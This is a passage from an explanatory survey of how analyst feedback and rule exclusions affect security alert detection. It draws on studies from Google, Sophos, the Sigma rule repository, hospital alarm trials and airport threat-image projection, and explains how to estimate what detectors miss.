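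The same question about grouping applies to two Japanese studies in the survey's top grade. Ban, Ndichu and colleagues (2021), in *Combat Security Alert Fatigue with AI-Assisted Techniques*, tested a filter on one organisation's alerts. According to the survey, the filter recognised 99.6% of the most critical alerts and wrongly flagged 0.001% of the others. The follow-up, *Breaking Alert Fatigue* (2023), reportedly cut false positives by 53%.

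The second system combines a filter that gives more weight to serious mistakes with a method for merging related alerts, so the 53% can't be credited to verdicts alone. The team built prototypes of the main components, but according to the survey, nobody followed the results over time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the filter would keep improving as reviewers used it, though a filter trained once on old verdicts may well be useful.

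### The same model with and without verdicts

Google's framework gives the cleanest estimate of how much analysts' verdicts help. A deliberately loose rule first picks out any event that might be an attack, and a small classifier then scores those events. Analysts investigate the highest-scoring ones, and their verdicts go into the next round of training. Recent verdicts carry the most weight, and each one loses its influence over 180 days.

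Momeni and colleagues tested the framework on reverse shells, attacks in which a hacked computer connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker type commands. They trained two copies of the classifier on the same data, then left one unchanged and retrained the other every day on the verdicts collected so far. The daily retraining started 180 days before the comparison. Both copies then classified a year's worth of commands from Google's internal logs.

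| | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 43 | 53 |
| False positives | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained model found all 43 attacks that the fixed one found, and ten more. A stricter threshold could also have removed false positives, but it couldn't have caught ten more attacks, so the reviewers' verdicts must have made the model better at telling malicious commands from harmless ones.

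The fixed model was a fairly weak baseline, however. It had gone about 18 months unchanged by the end of the test, and even a team with no feedback loop would probably have adjusted it at some point. The test also covered only one type of attack. Nobody knows how many attacks both copies missed, including any that the loose rule had already discarded.

The live results agree with the replay but are harder to interpret. Precision generally rose between September 2023 and May 2025 for the four types of detection that Momeni and colleagues tracked, measured over the latest 100 investigations. They did not run a live version without feedback for comparison, so precision could also have risen because attacks or authorised break-in tests became more common. The long period also provides limited data. The reverse-shell detector sends analysts about one case every two days, so 100 investigations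 take about seven months, and the whole period contains only about three separate batches of that size.

The framework's reduction in volume comes mostly from the loose rule, which doesn't learn from feedback. Google's systems log about 250 billion events a day. The rule cuts these to about 70,000 possible reverse shells, the classifier leaves five, and merging duplicates brings the average to 0.48. The team sets the classifier's threshold to produce a chosen number of cases a day, so a short queue doesn't show that the classifier has learned.

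Better starting data also helped. Momeni and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 3,600 commands that an expert had spent several days collecting. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88. The score was 0.95 with 20,000 examples that a language model produced in about 20 minutes. A team that introduced the new data and the feedback loop together could easily credit the loop with improvement that came from the data.

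### Closing alerts on a live queue

The best evidence from live use is for AACT, although it comes from Sophos, the company that runs the system. Sophos monitors other organisations' networks, and its analysts decide whether each alert deserves an investigation. AACT estimates how likely analysts are to investigate an alert, mainly from how often they have recently investigated that category of alert for the same customer. It closes alerts with a low estimate and ranks the rest.

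Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Sophos had already done the usual merging of duplicates and rule-based filtering.

In a six-month data set of 1.2 million alerts, about 13% ended in an investigation, compared with 34% of those that AACT left for analysts. An investigation isn't proof of an attack, but the increase shows that AACT was mostly closing alerts that analysts didn't need.

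To estimate how often AACT closes alerts that deserve investigation, Sophos also sends analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. Their answers put this false-negative rate at 1.36%, below the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues give as a typical limit for filters in production.

If this small rate is a share of all the alerts that deserved an investigation, and such alerts were as common among the 3.1 million as in the data set, AACT would have wrongly closed between 5,000 and 6,000 alerts in six months. Sophos puts the number at less than one a week for each customer. It says that in all but two cases, the same incident also set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. In both exceptions, analysts had mislabelled alerts and AACT had learned from the mistakes.

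The spot checks measure disagreement with analysts, so they can't reveal a threat that the analysts would also have dismissed. The evaluation also had no comparison group. Nobody reported how many alerts the analysts wrongly dismissed before AACT, and a tired analyst with more than twice as many alerts might have missed more than 1.36%. Sophos says that its analysts now notify customers noticeably faster, but gives no figures. Its account is more useful than most vendor claims because it describes how the company looked for errors, but no independent team has checked it yet.

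Most of AACT's benefit may come from tracking how often each category of alert turns out to be malicious. Its designers compared AACT with a simple tally of those rates on the alerts from simulated networks. When both removed 95% of the queue, AACT missed 9% of the malicious alerts and the tally missed 12%. The simulated alerts were less varied than real ones, and the designers say that AACT also beat a similar tally on Sophos's own data. Still, a team without machine-learning specialists could probably get a good part of the gain by recording verdicts for each category and reviewing them regularly.

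### Alarm settings on hospital wards

Hospitals have tested new alarm settings on working wards, though staff rather than a model chose the settings. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known example, a trial at Boston Medical Center on one ward where monitors continuously track patients' hearts. Staff had noticed that most of the lower-level "warning" alarms called for no action, so the hospital silenced many of these and upgraded the more serious ones to "crisis" alarms, which a nurse has to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

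This was a one-off clean-up based on what staff had learned from past alarms. Whalen and colleagues reported no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac arrest fell by half. These results are reassuring, but cardiac arrests are rare on a single ward and the study compared the ward only with its own past, so the drop could easily be chance. The study was also too small to rule out a rare but serious harm.

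Later research hasn't settled whether alarms can be reduced safely. In a systematic review of hospital monitor alarms, Paine and colleagues (2016) concluded that several measures might do so, but they called for more rigorous studies that also look for unintended consequences.

A randomised trial at a children's hospital came closer to a continuing feedback loop. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2018), staff on some wards used their regular safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms and consider changes to the monitoring. The discussions did not lower those wards' overall alarm rate compared with the other wards. Discussing a few patients at a time may have affected too small a share of the alarms, whereas the change in Boston applied to every patient on the ward.

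## How can feedback make detection worse?

Feedback can make a team's alert queue shorter and more accurate while its detector misses more threats. The system may learn only from events it already flags, repeat reviewers' mistakes or rely on verdicts that no longer apply. Attackers may also benefit from what the system has learned to ignore. Exclusions are especially worrying because people seldom remove them. In one public collection of detection rules, an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

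### Learning only from flagged events

Reviewers normally give verdicts only on alerts. If a harmful event raises no alert, nobody labels it, so the system gets no sign that it missed the event. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. They argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work here. Those corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which is impossible if some kind of event never gets a label.

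Suppose the 20 harmful events in the earlier example are 14 password-guessing attempts and six data thefts. The detector catches 13 of the attempts and five of the thefts, but its data-theft alerts are false much more often than its password-guessing alerts. Reviewers judge every alert correctly, and the system learns from their verdicts to drop most data-theft alerts.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
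|---|---|---|
| True password alerts | 13 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| True data-theft alerts | 5 of 818 | 1 of 100 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |

The team can see that precision has more than doubled and that the queue is less than a third as long, but not that the detection rate has fallen, because nobody has reviewed the six harmful events that now raise no alert. At the costs assumed earlier, alerts are worth reviewing if at least one in 500 is true. Of the 718 alerts that disappeared, four were true, or about one in 180, so they were worth reviewing. The next round of training will also have only one new example of data theft, instead of five.

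*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) measured a similar effect in auditing, where a model ranks a company's accounting entries and an auditor checks the top of the list. Their artificial ledger had 102,429 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight kinds. A simulated auditor checked 25 entries at a time, and the model retrained after each batch. The table shows averages over three runs.

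| First 100 entries checked | Anomalies found | Kinds found |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retrained without the verdicts | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Retrained with the verdicts | 68.3 | 3.0 |

The verdicts helped the model find many more anomalies, but mostly of a kind it was already finding. In each run with verdicts, a single kind made up 79% to 91% of the anomalies it found. In one run, the model found 55 entries involving hidden bank accounts, up from 15 in the original ranking, but only nine suspiciously large payments, down from 46.

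Four of the eight kinds of anomaly never turned up, with or without verdicts. Feedback didn't cause those misses, and it probably couldn't have prevented them for three of the four kinds, because the signs lay in links between entries and the model scored each entry separately. Three runs on one artificial ledger also can't show how often feedback narrows a search. But *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports the same combination in image and language models, where retraining on data shaped by a model's own outputs can make the model more useful while amplifying its biases.

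The direct remedy is to randomly check events that raised no alert, as Vishwakarma and colleagues did. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a medical variant, randomly withholding some alerts that advise doctors against a test so that the results of those tests remain available. Gronewald and colleagues recommend reporting how many kinds of anomaly a system finds as well as the total number of anomalies, and designing the system to look for kinds that no reviewer has seen.

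A team can also keep a second detector that doesn't learn from verdicts. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared several models on 74,909 alerts that analysts had judged. One was an isolation forest, which used no verdicts, and another had learned from alerts that analysts had confirmed as harmless. Both received the same seven facts about each alert, and few of the alerts they ranked highest were false. Yet their top 32 groups of alerts had none in common, so each could catch threats that the other ranked low.

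### Wrong and inconsistent verdicts

Verdicts on flagged events can be wrong too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European operations centre six cases based on real alerts from their own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and to explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right but correctly explained only 22 of those 60.

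Eleven analysts recognised that one set of alerts about software developers' network traffic was false, but only one gave the right reason, that a firewall rule allowed the traffic. Some explanations for other cases just repeated the name of the alert. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain a case well. Several analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's list of equipment.

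A correct verdict with a wrong explanation does little harm if the analyst only closes the alert, but an exclusion based on that explanation may cover the wrong events. The study may make the analysts look worse than they are, because they worked alone under time pressure and, as Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge, may have known reasons they weren't used to writing down.

Of the 12 decisions that weren't correct, nine were wrong verdicts and three were left blank. Analysts dismissed the threat in four of 23 verdicts on real threats and reported one in five of the 46 verdicts on harmless alerts. Applied to the 1,018 alerts from the middle setting, these error rates would give the system about 15 correct examples of threats and 109 harmless alerts labelled as threats. Everyday alerts are probably easier than these cases, which the researchers chose to vary in difficulty. But even if analysts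 mislabelled only 1% of the harmless alerts, the system would get ten wrong examples of threats and at most 18 right ones.

The right answer isn't always clear either. Moosmann and colleagues count a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but say in a footnote that it was a true one, because the machine should never have sent that traffic. In *REFINE*, a study of triage at a large company's operations centre, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) note that analysts may give the same alert different verdicts for legitimate reasons, such as different standards or knowledge of the context. A system that learns from all of them needs a rule for whose standard to follow.

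Feedback can also make old mistakes hard to detect. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the monitoring software gave an alert predicted the analysts' verdict almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.995. The categories may be very accurate, but if past verdicts helped to shape them, they could repeat the organisation's old biases, and their agreement with new verdicts would be little evidence of accuracy. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

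Moosmann and colleagues suggest regular review sessions and practice in writing explanations, but they tested neither. A second opinion would probably help more. Three of the 12 analysts dismissed an alert about a machine trying to contact an attacker's server. If two analysts had needed to agree independently before closing it, a random pair would have dismissed it about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for one analyst. Few teams can review every alert twice, so it makes sense to save second opinions for verdicts that will suppress later alerts.

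### Out-of-date verdicts

A reviewer's correct verdict can become wrong over time. If the company in the impossible-travel example gives up its VPN's address range, the tag that marks those addresses as safe will remain until somebody removes it. A verdict that an alert is urgent can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues give the example of a malicious address that calls for an urgent response only until the company blocks it.

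Retraining on newer data helps but may not fully solve the problem. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods, and their F1 scores fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained detectors scored 6% to 10% higher than one left unchanged, but their scores also fell. Fraud became rarer during the test, which may explain part of the fall.

New kinds of alert also appear. In one stream of security alerts that *STRAL* (2026) analyses, 392 of the 695 alert signatures were absent from the earlier data used to fit the model. The model has no past verdicts on these new signatures, though the underlying behaviour may not have changed.

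Chen and colleagues tested how well lessons from old verdicts apply to later alerts. They gave a language-model agent 100 alerts of one type with analysts' verdicts, from which it wrote triage instructions, and then tested it on 150 later alerts of the same type. They compared their own method, REFINE, with two general-purpose methods, GEPA and ACE, and with the same agent without past verdicts. The table shows the share of real threats among the later alerts that each version passed on to analysts.

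| Type of alert | No past verdicts | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98% | 85% | 84% | 100% |
| Suspicious programs | 77% | 49% | 58% | 81% |
| Theft of login credentials | 83% | 49% | 92% | 100% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Feedback made the agent miss more threats of all four types with GEPA, and of two types with ACE. Both methods still improved overall accuracy on all four types because the agent correctly closed more false alerts, so a team that measured only accuracy would have counted both as successes.

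On suspicious programs, ACE caught 99% of the threats among the old alerts and 58% among the later ones. The agent without past verdicts fell only from 81% to 77%, so the later alerts were only slightly harder. Most of ACE's decline therefore looks like overfitting, meaning its instructions fitted the alerts it had learned from too closely.

REFINE rejects any set of instructions that would have missed a known threat among the 100 old alerts. This safeguard did well in the test, but it left analysts with more false alerts. On credential theft, REFINE classified 54% of the later alerts correctly, compared with 87% for GEPA and 82% for ACE. The test had only five to 66 threats of each type, and it relied on the analysts' own verdicts to identify them.

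Chen and colleagues propose keeping the instructions current by relearning them from the latest alerts whenever accuracy drops or a spot check finds that the agent closed a real threat. Their published tests cover only one round of learning. They advise against accumulating old examples because they could tie the system to outdated standards. Google's framework also phases out old verdicts.

Discarding old verdicts quickly is also risky, because the system could lose what it learned about an attack that happens only once every few years. It may be better to let "harmless" verdicts expire sooner than "harmful" ones, because an outdated "harmless" verdict can hide an attack, while an outdated "harmful" one usually leads to an unnecessary review.

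### When an attacker benefits

These problems can arise without anyone intending them, but they help any attacker whose attack falls within the activity a system has learned to ignore, even one who doesn't know what the system ignores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts sometimes suppress whole classes of alerts, leaving gaps that a skilled attacker could exploit. Tests of feedback methods often leave out this danger. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody has tampered with the alerts their system learns from.

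A cautious team would let feedback lower an alert's priority automatically but require a person's approval to suppress the alert. It would also keep some detectors outside the feedback loop and restrict access to its list of exclusions. Before each change takes effect, the team can run past attacks through the new settings to confirm that they still raise alerts. REFINE's safeguard works on this principle, but such a check covers only attacks the team already knows about.

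### The Sigma exclusion study

Exclusions are the easiest kind of feedback to study because they appear in the rule's text. Companies rarely publish their rules, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, analysed Sigma, a public collection of rules that many organisations and security products use. In a typical case, a rule for detecting deleted system tasks kept raising alerts during upgrades of Windows' own antivirus program, and a maintainer added an exclusion to stop them.

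The study covers nine years and 8,234 revisions that changed what a rule detects. A program compared the rule before and after each revision, and counted the revision as adding an exclusion if it expanded the rule's exclusions without also adding something new to detect.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. Exclusions rose from 3.3% of revisions in the first half of the period to 7.9% in the second.

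Dhananjeyan and Kumaran then estimated how long exclusions last, using the Kaplan–Meier method. Many exclusions were still in force when the data ended, so their full lifespans are unknown. The method counts each of these up to the end of the data.

| Time since the exclusion was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

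About three-quarters of the removals happened within a year, and hardly any after two. Some recorded removals were only rewrites. One rule gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force at the end, and maintainers had rewritten the other three in a slightly different form. According to a comment beside one broad exclusion in that rule, users should replace it with the specific programs they run. The public version has kept the broad exclusion for three and a half years.

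Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers revisit a rule sooner when no other rule in the collection covers the same attack technique (p = 0.49), as they probably would if they gave priority to the riskiest exclusions. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% of the 1,268 on rules with some backup. Their conclusion that persistence doesn't depend on backup coverage is too strong, because the smaller group had only eight removals and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

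They suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert. An exclusion stops the alerts that might have shown it to be out of date or too broad. The rule still raises alerts about other events, so it appears to be working normally. This would explain why most removals come early, while somebody still remembers the change. But the same pattern would appear if maintainers quickly corrected their mistakes and the remaining exclusions were all sensible. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because it has no record of the events that the exclusions suppressed.

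It also can't show that any exclusion caused a missed attack. Sigma is a public collection of rules, not a working system, and organisations can change the rules before using them. Each exclusion may have been a reasonable response to a real nuisance. Maintainers' notes give this some support. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes on added exclusions, compared with 3% of those on unrelated revisions.

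Only the lead author checked the program's classifications, labelling 120 revisions by hand and failing to decide on 27. Among the rest, 48 of the 58 additions the program identified were genuine, or 83%. But some known errors make the ratio of additions to withdrawals too low. For example, the program may count a withdrawal when a maintainer replaces several specific exclusions with a single broader one.

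### Rules that never settle

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) describes a less one-sided process. Long and Evans followed 6,859 rules from Sigma and a similar Splunk collection and found that maintainers had changed what 56% of them detect. They used a language model to infer the purpose of each change and found that about 30% of the revised Sigma rules had alternated between catching more and reducing false positives. Of the 344 Sigma rules that had switched direction at least twice, 58% were still switching when the data ended.

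Maintainers repeatedly switched one Splunk rule about new administrator accounts between a broad version, which could respond to either of two events, and a narrow one that required both. Long and Evans think maintainers revisit such choices partly because they lack feedback from working systems on which version does better.

Long and Evans found that maintainers often reverse their changes, while Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that exclusions stay. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. When maintainers restored a Sigma rule's earlier structure in the very next revision, the median delay was 114.5 hours (less than five days). That figure leaves out every change that nobody reversed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed every exclusion from the day it was added, including the 31% that only lengthened an existing list and so left the rule's structure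 unchanged.

Maintainers can also broaden a rule by adding things for it to detect, without removing its exclusions. Long and Evans classified 41% of Sigma revisions as broadening and 30% as reducing false positives. So Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's claim that detection rules "narrow over time" is stronger than their evidence supports. Exclusions accumulate, but a rule with several may still detect more than it did at first.

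### Which safeguards on exclusions work?

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving exclusions an expiry or review date and checking the broadest ones first. They also point out that no one is responsible for removing exclusions, although someone is responsible for adding them when false alerts appear, which suggests naming an owner and recording a reason for each one. They tested none of these measures, so the case for each depends on how well it addresses the likely cause of the problem.

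An expiry date is the most promising safeguard because the alerts return when the exclusion lapses, and a reviewer can then judge them. A date that only triggers a reminder is weaker, since a busy analyst can renew the exclusion without checking it. The right period depends on the exclusion. Microsoft Sentinel's 24-hour default suits a one-day security test but would be a nuisance for a permanent VPN, which might need a check every six or twelve months. Where returning alerts would overwhelm the team, the system could keep suppressing them but count them and show a reviewer a few.

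An exclusion's named owner is responsible for checking it, but people change roles and leave. It is safer to assign exclusions to a team, or to hand them over formally when an owner moves on. Owners also need time for this. At five minutes each, checking the 1,381 exclusions still in force in the Sigma study would take about 115 hours.

A recorded reason helps a colleague decide when to remove an exclusion, but Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that many reasons will be vague or wrong. The form should therefore require a fact that another person can verify, such as who owns an address, rather than an impression such as "this looks normal".

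A team can sensibly limit the work by reviewing the broadest exclusions first. About a quarter of the Sigma exclusions based on file locations cover a whole folder or a similarly wide pattern, and a program can find these from the text of the rules. A broad exclusion may still be correct, since a company may use the software everywhere. A team could also start with exclusions on rules that have no backup. The Sigma study found only 63 of those still in force, which would take about five hours to check at the same pace.

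A team that wants better evidence could run its own trial by giving a random half of its new exclusions an expiry date, then recording how many false alerts return and whether any real threats appear with them.

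## How can anyone tell what the system is missing?

To estimate how many threats raised no alert, a team has to look outside the alert queue. It can check unflagged events, plant threats of its own, compare several sources of reports, or search old records again with a better detector. Each method finds some kinds of missed threats but not others, and none gives a precise total when threats are very rare.

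### Why verdicts give precision but not the detection rate

In the base-rate example, reviewers who judge all 1,018 alerts find 18 true ones, so they can calculate the precision. The detection rate also depends on how many harmful events raised no alert, and nobody looked at those. It is 90% if there were two such events and 8% if there were 200, but reviewers would see the same alerts and reach the same verdicts in both cases.

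Reviewers can also miss threats that the system did flag, in alerts they dismissed or never read. These are much easier to find than threats the system never flagged. If the team reads the top 150 of the 1,018 alerts, about one in 226 of the unread ones is true, whereas only about one in 500,000 unflagged events is harmful. Checking a random sample of unread and dismissed alerts is therefore a good place to start.

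### Random checks of unflagged events

The simplest way to look for threats that raised no alert is to review unflagged events picked at random. Suppose a team checks n of them and finds nothing harmful. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share, p, is the value at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen events that the system didn't flag and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged events are harmful. That could still mean 1,000 missed events in a million. If the system correctly flagged 18 harmful events, it could have caught as few as 18 of 1,018, or 1.8%. The checks would take 250 hours at 12 an hour, or 20 days for a team that can review 150 alerts a day.

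A single best estimate is no more useful than the limit. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which estimates detection rates from samples of both flagged and unflagged items, warns of serious bias when targets are extremely rare and samples are small. In the example, the true detection rate is 90%, but more than 99% of samples of 3,000 would contain neither of the two missed events, and the team would estimate 100%. If a sample contained one of them, the team would count it as 333 missed events and estimate 5%.

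*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of verdicts needed to estimate a detection rate rises in inverse proportion to the share of events that are harmful. By its formula, if 20 events in a million are harmful, estimating a 90% detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 1.7 million randomly chosen events. Meta reviews samples of what people view on Facebook and Instagram, but for the rarest violations it publishes only an upper limit on their frequency.

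Random checks work better when harm is common. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random patient records a month for four years to look for harm caused by care. That is only 960 records, too few to learn much about a one-in-a-million event. Even for rare threats, a random sample with no misses in it can rule out a very large failure, such as a broken rule that lets through 0.5% of all events, and reviewers don't have to guess where the misses are.

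Reviewers' mistakes can swamp the result. If they wrongly call 0.1% of harmless events harmful, 3,000 checks will produce about three false finds, which would look like 1,000 missed threats in a million events. A standard correction is:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless events that reviewers call harmful, and r is the share of harmful events they recognise. For rare threats, a team would need to know f very precisely, which takes a separate large sample. Getting a second opinion on every event a reviewer calls harmful is more practical. Meta may have two people label a sample, with a third to settle disagreements.

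### Checking more events near the threshold

Harmful events are more common just below the alert threshold than far below it, so a team can check a larger share of events there and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose it checks 3,000 unflagged events over 30 days, half from the band between the middle and loose settings in the earlier example and half from everything below that band.

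| | Just below the threshold | Everything lower |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged events | 30,030 | About 29.9 million |
| Harmful events among them | 30 | 30 |
| Events checked | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Events that each check stands for | 20 | About 20,000 |
| Harmful events found, on average | 1.5 | 0.0015 |

Checking 3,000 events completely at random would find an average of 0.006 harmful events, so the uneven sample finds about 250 times as many. The team then weights each harmful event it finds by the number of events it represents. Finding two near the threshold would give an estimate of 40 missed threats, reasonably close to the actual 30.

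The other 30 will almost certainly stay hidden. If one did turn up, it would add 20,000 to the estimate. The method is right on average over many samples, but nearly every sample gives too low a total.

Large platforms use more gradual versions of this method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Pinterest selects items with a probability that depends on their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels the sample. For three kinds of violation, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

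Favouring high scores too strongly can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by their score narrowed the interval by 46%. Weighting them by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then counted so heavily.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes a similar system at YouTube and derives a rule in which the sampling rate rises with the square root of the risk. An item 100 times as likely to be harmful is then ten times as likely to be checked. The split in the table favors high scores much more heavily, which is partly why the team learns so little about low scores.

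Liu also describes two ways these estimates can mislead. When a sample contains few or no harmful items from the low-scoring region, the usual formula can produce a confidence interval that is too narrow. People trying to evade the detector may also learn to make content that scores low. Liu recommends drawing part of the sample, typically 10% to 50%, without regard to the score. With a 10% share, no item can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a plain random sample.

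Another option is to divide events into groups first and sample by score within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on six data sets. On breast-cancer data, where scores were a poor guide to the model's errors, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method cut the average squared error by about 40%. On images of handwritten digits, however, sampling by score alone did better than the combined method. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of cases, more than 200 times the base rate in the security example, so the gains may not carry over.

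### Planted threats in airport screening

Because real threats are rare, a team can create artificial ones and see whether anyone catches them. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener flags a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it.

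In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests, with the odds of finding the item about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score.

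But the screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images. One reason may be that some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. An estimated 34% of the airport's planted images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in trays (65%) than with bags (8%).

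Scoring individual screeners also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended standard required 159 to 324 images, depending on the period. Scores rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether screeners had become more skilled or got used to the pictures.

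Planting threats may also make people better at finding them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 76% of the real targets when researchers mixed in planted ones, compared with 68% without them. False alarms did not increase. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common.

But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. A reviewer's score on planted threats may therefore overestimate their ability to find other threats, partly because the tests themselves improve performance on the planted kind.

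Someone also has to collect and analyse the results. The US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) recommended that American airports submit complete results from their planted images to a national database and that the screening agency analyse them nationally.

### Planted attacks in operations centres

Airport tests of this type measure the screener, but a planted cyberattack can also test the logs and the detector. Rosso and colleagues built their tool for such tests before using it in the student experiment on rule tuning. It has a library of recorded traffic from different stages of an attack, such as scanning a network, breaking in and controlling a machine remotely. The tool joins several recordings into one attack, changes the addresses to fit the organisation's network, and adds the result to live or recorded traffic. The analysts don't know when the attack will come or what it will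 target. Afterwards, the tool compares their reports with what it planted.

The idea comes from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, where physicists insert artificial signals because they have no independent record of the real ones. Operations centres also lack an independent record of real attacks.

Planted attacks are efficient because every test involves a threat. If a centre catches all 30 planted attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such attacks is about 10%. A random sample would need about 1.5 million events to include 30 harmful ones.

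That limit applies only to attacks like the planted ones. In the earlier example, where feedback suppressed most data-theft alerts, a team that planted only password-guessing attacks would estimate a 93% detection rate when the true rate was 70%. The team should also plant the kinds of attack it catches least often, and vary them, but it can't plant a technique nobody has thought of. It has to make sure no exclusion covers the test's addresses, and keep verdicts on planted attacks out of the detector's training data.

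*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends recording separately whether a system logged an attack, detected it and raised an alert, and whether anybody acted. This is fairly easy with a planted attack, because the team knows exactly what should have appeared at each stage.

### Comparing independent channels

A team may also learn about incidents from employees, customers or other organisations. If two such channels work independently, the team can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

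Suppose the detector finds 40 incidents in a year, employees report 25, and 20 are on both lists. The detector found 20 of the employees' 25, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so the detector and the employees both missed about five.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives the same calculation in another form. The number on neither list is b × c / a, where a is the number on both lists and b and c are the numbers on only the first and only the second. Here that is 20 × 5 / 20, or five. With numbers this small, chance could put the total between 45 and about 56.

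The bigger problem is that channels are seldom independent. Suppose another 30 incidents left no trace in the logs and did nothing an employee would notice. The true total would be 80, but the estimate would still be 50 because neither list would change. Shared blind spots like this make the estimate too low, and so does communication between the channels, because it increases the overlap. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a doctor may record a death as work-related because the police and labour inspectors already know about it.

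According to the Norwegian study, nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check for dependence, although only one study in its review did so. The Philippine researchers instead merged two official sources that relied heavily on each other and compared the result with church records.

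A small overlap can also make the estimate too high. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a review of hospital records found 441 harmed patients, while complaints, claims and incident reports involved 348 patients. Only 16 were in both groups. The formula would give a total of nearly 9,600, but many of the reports concerned problems that didn't count as harm in the records review. Before comparing two lists, a team needs to check that both cover the same kind of event.

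### Rescanning old records

A team that gets a better detector can run it on old logs and review anything the previous one missed, as Anthropic has done with transcripts of its models' work. The results give an upper limit on the old detector's detection rate. In Google's replay of a year of commands, for example, the retrained model found 53 attacks and the fixed model found 43, so the fixed model caught at most 81% of the attacks.

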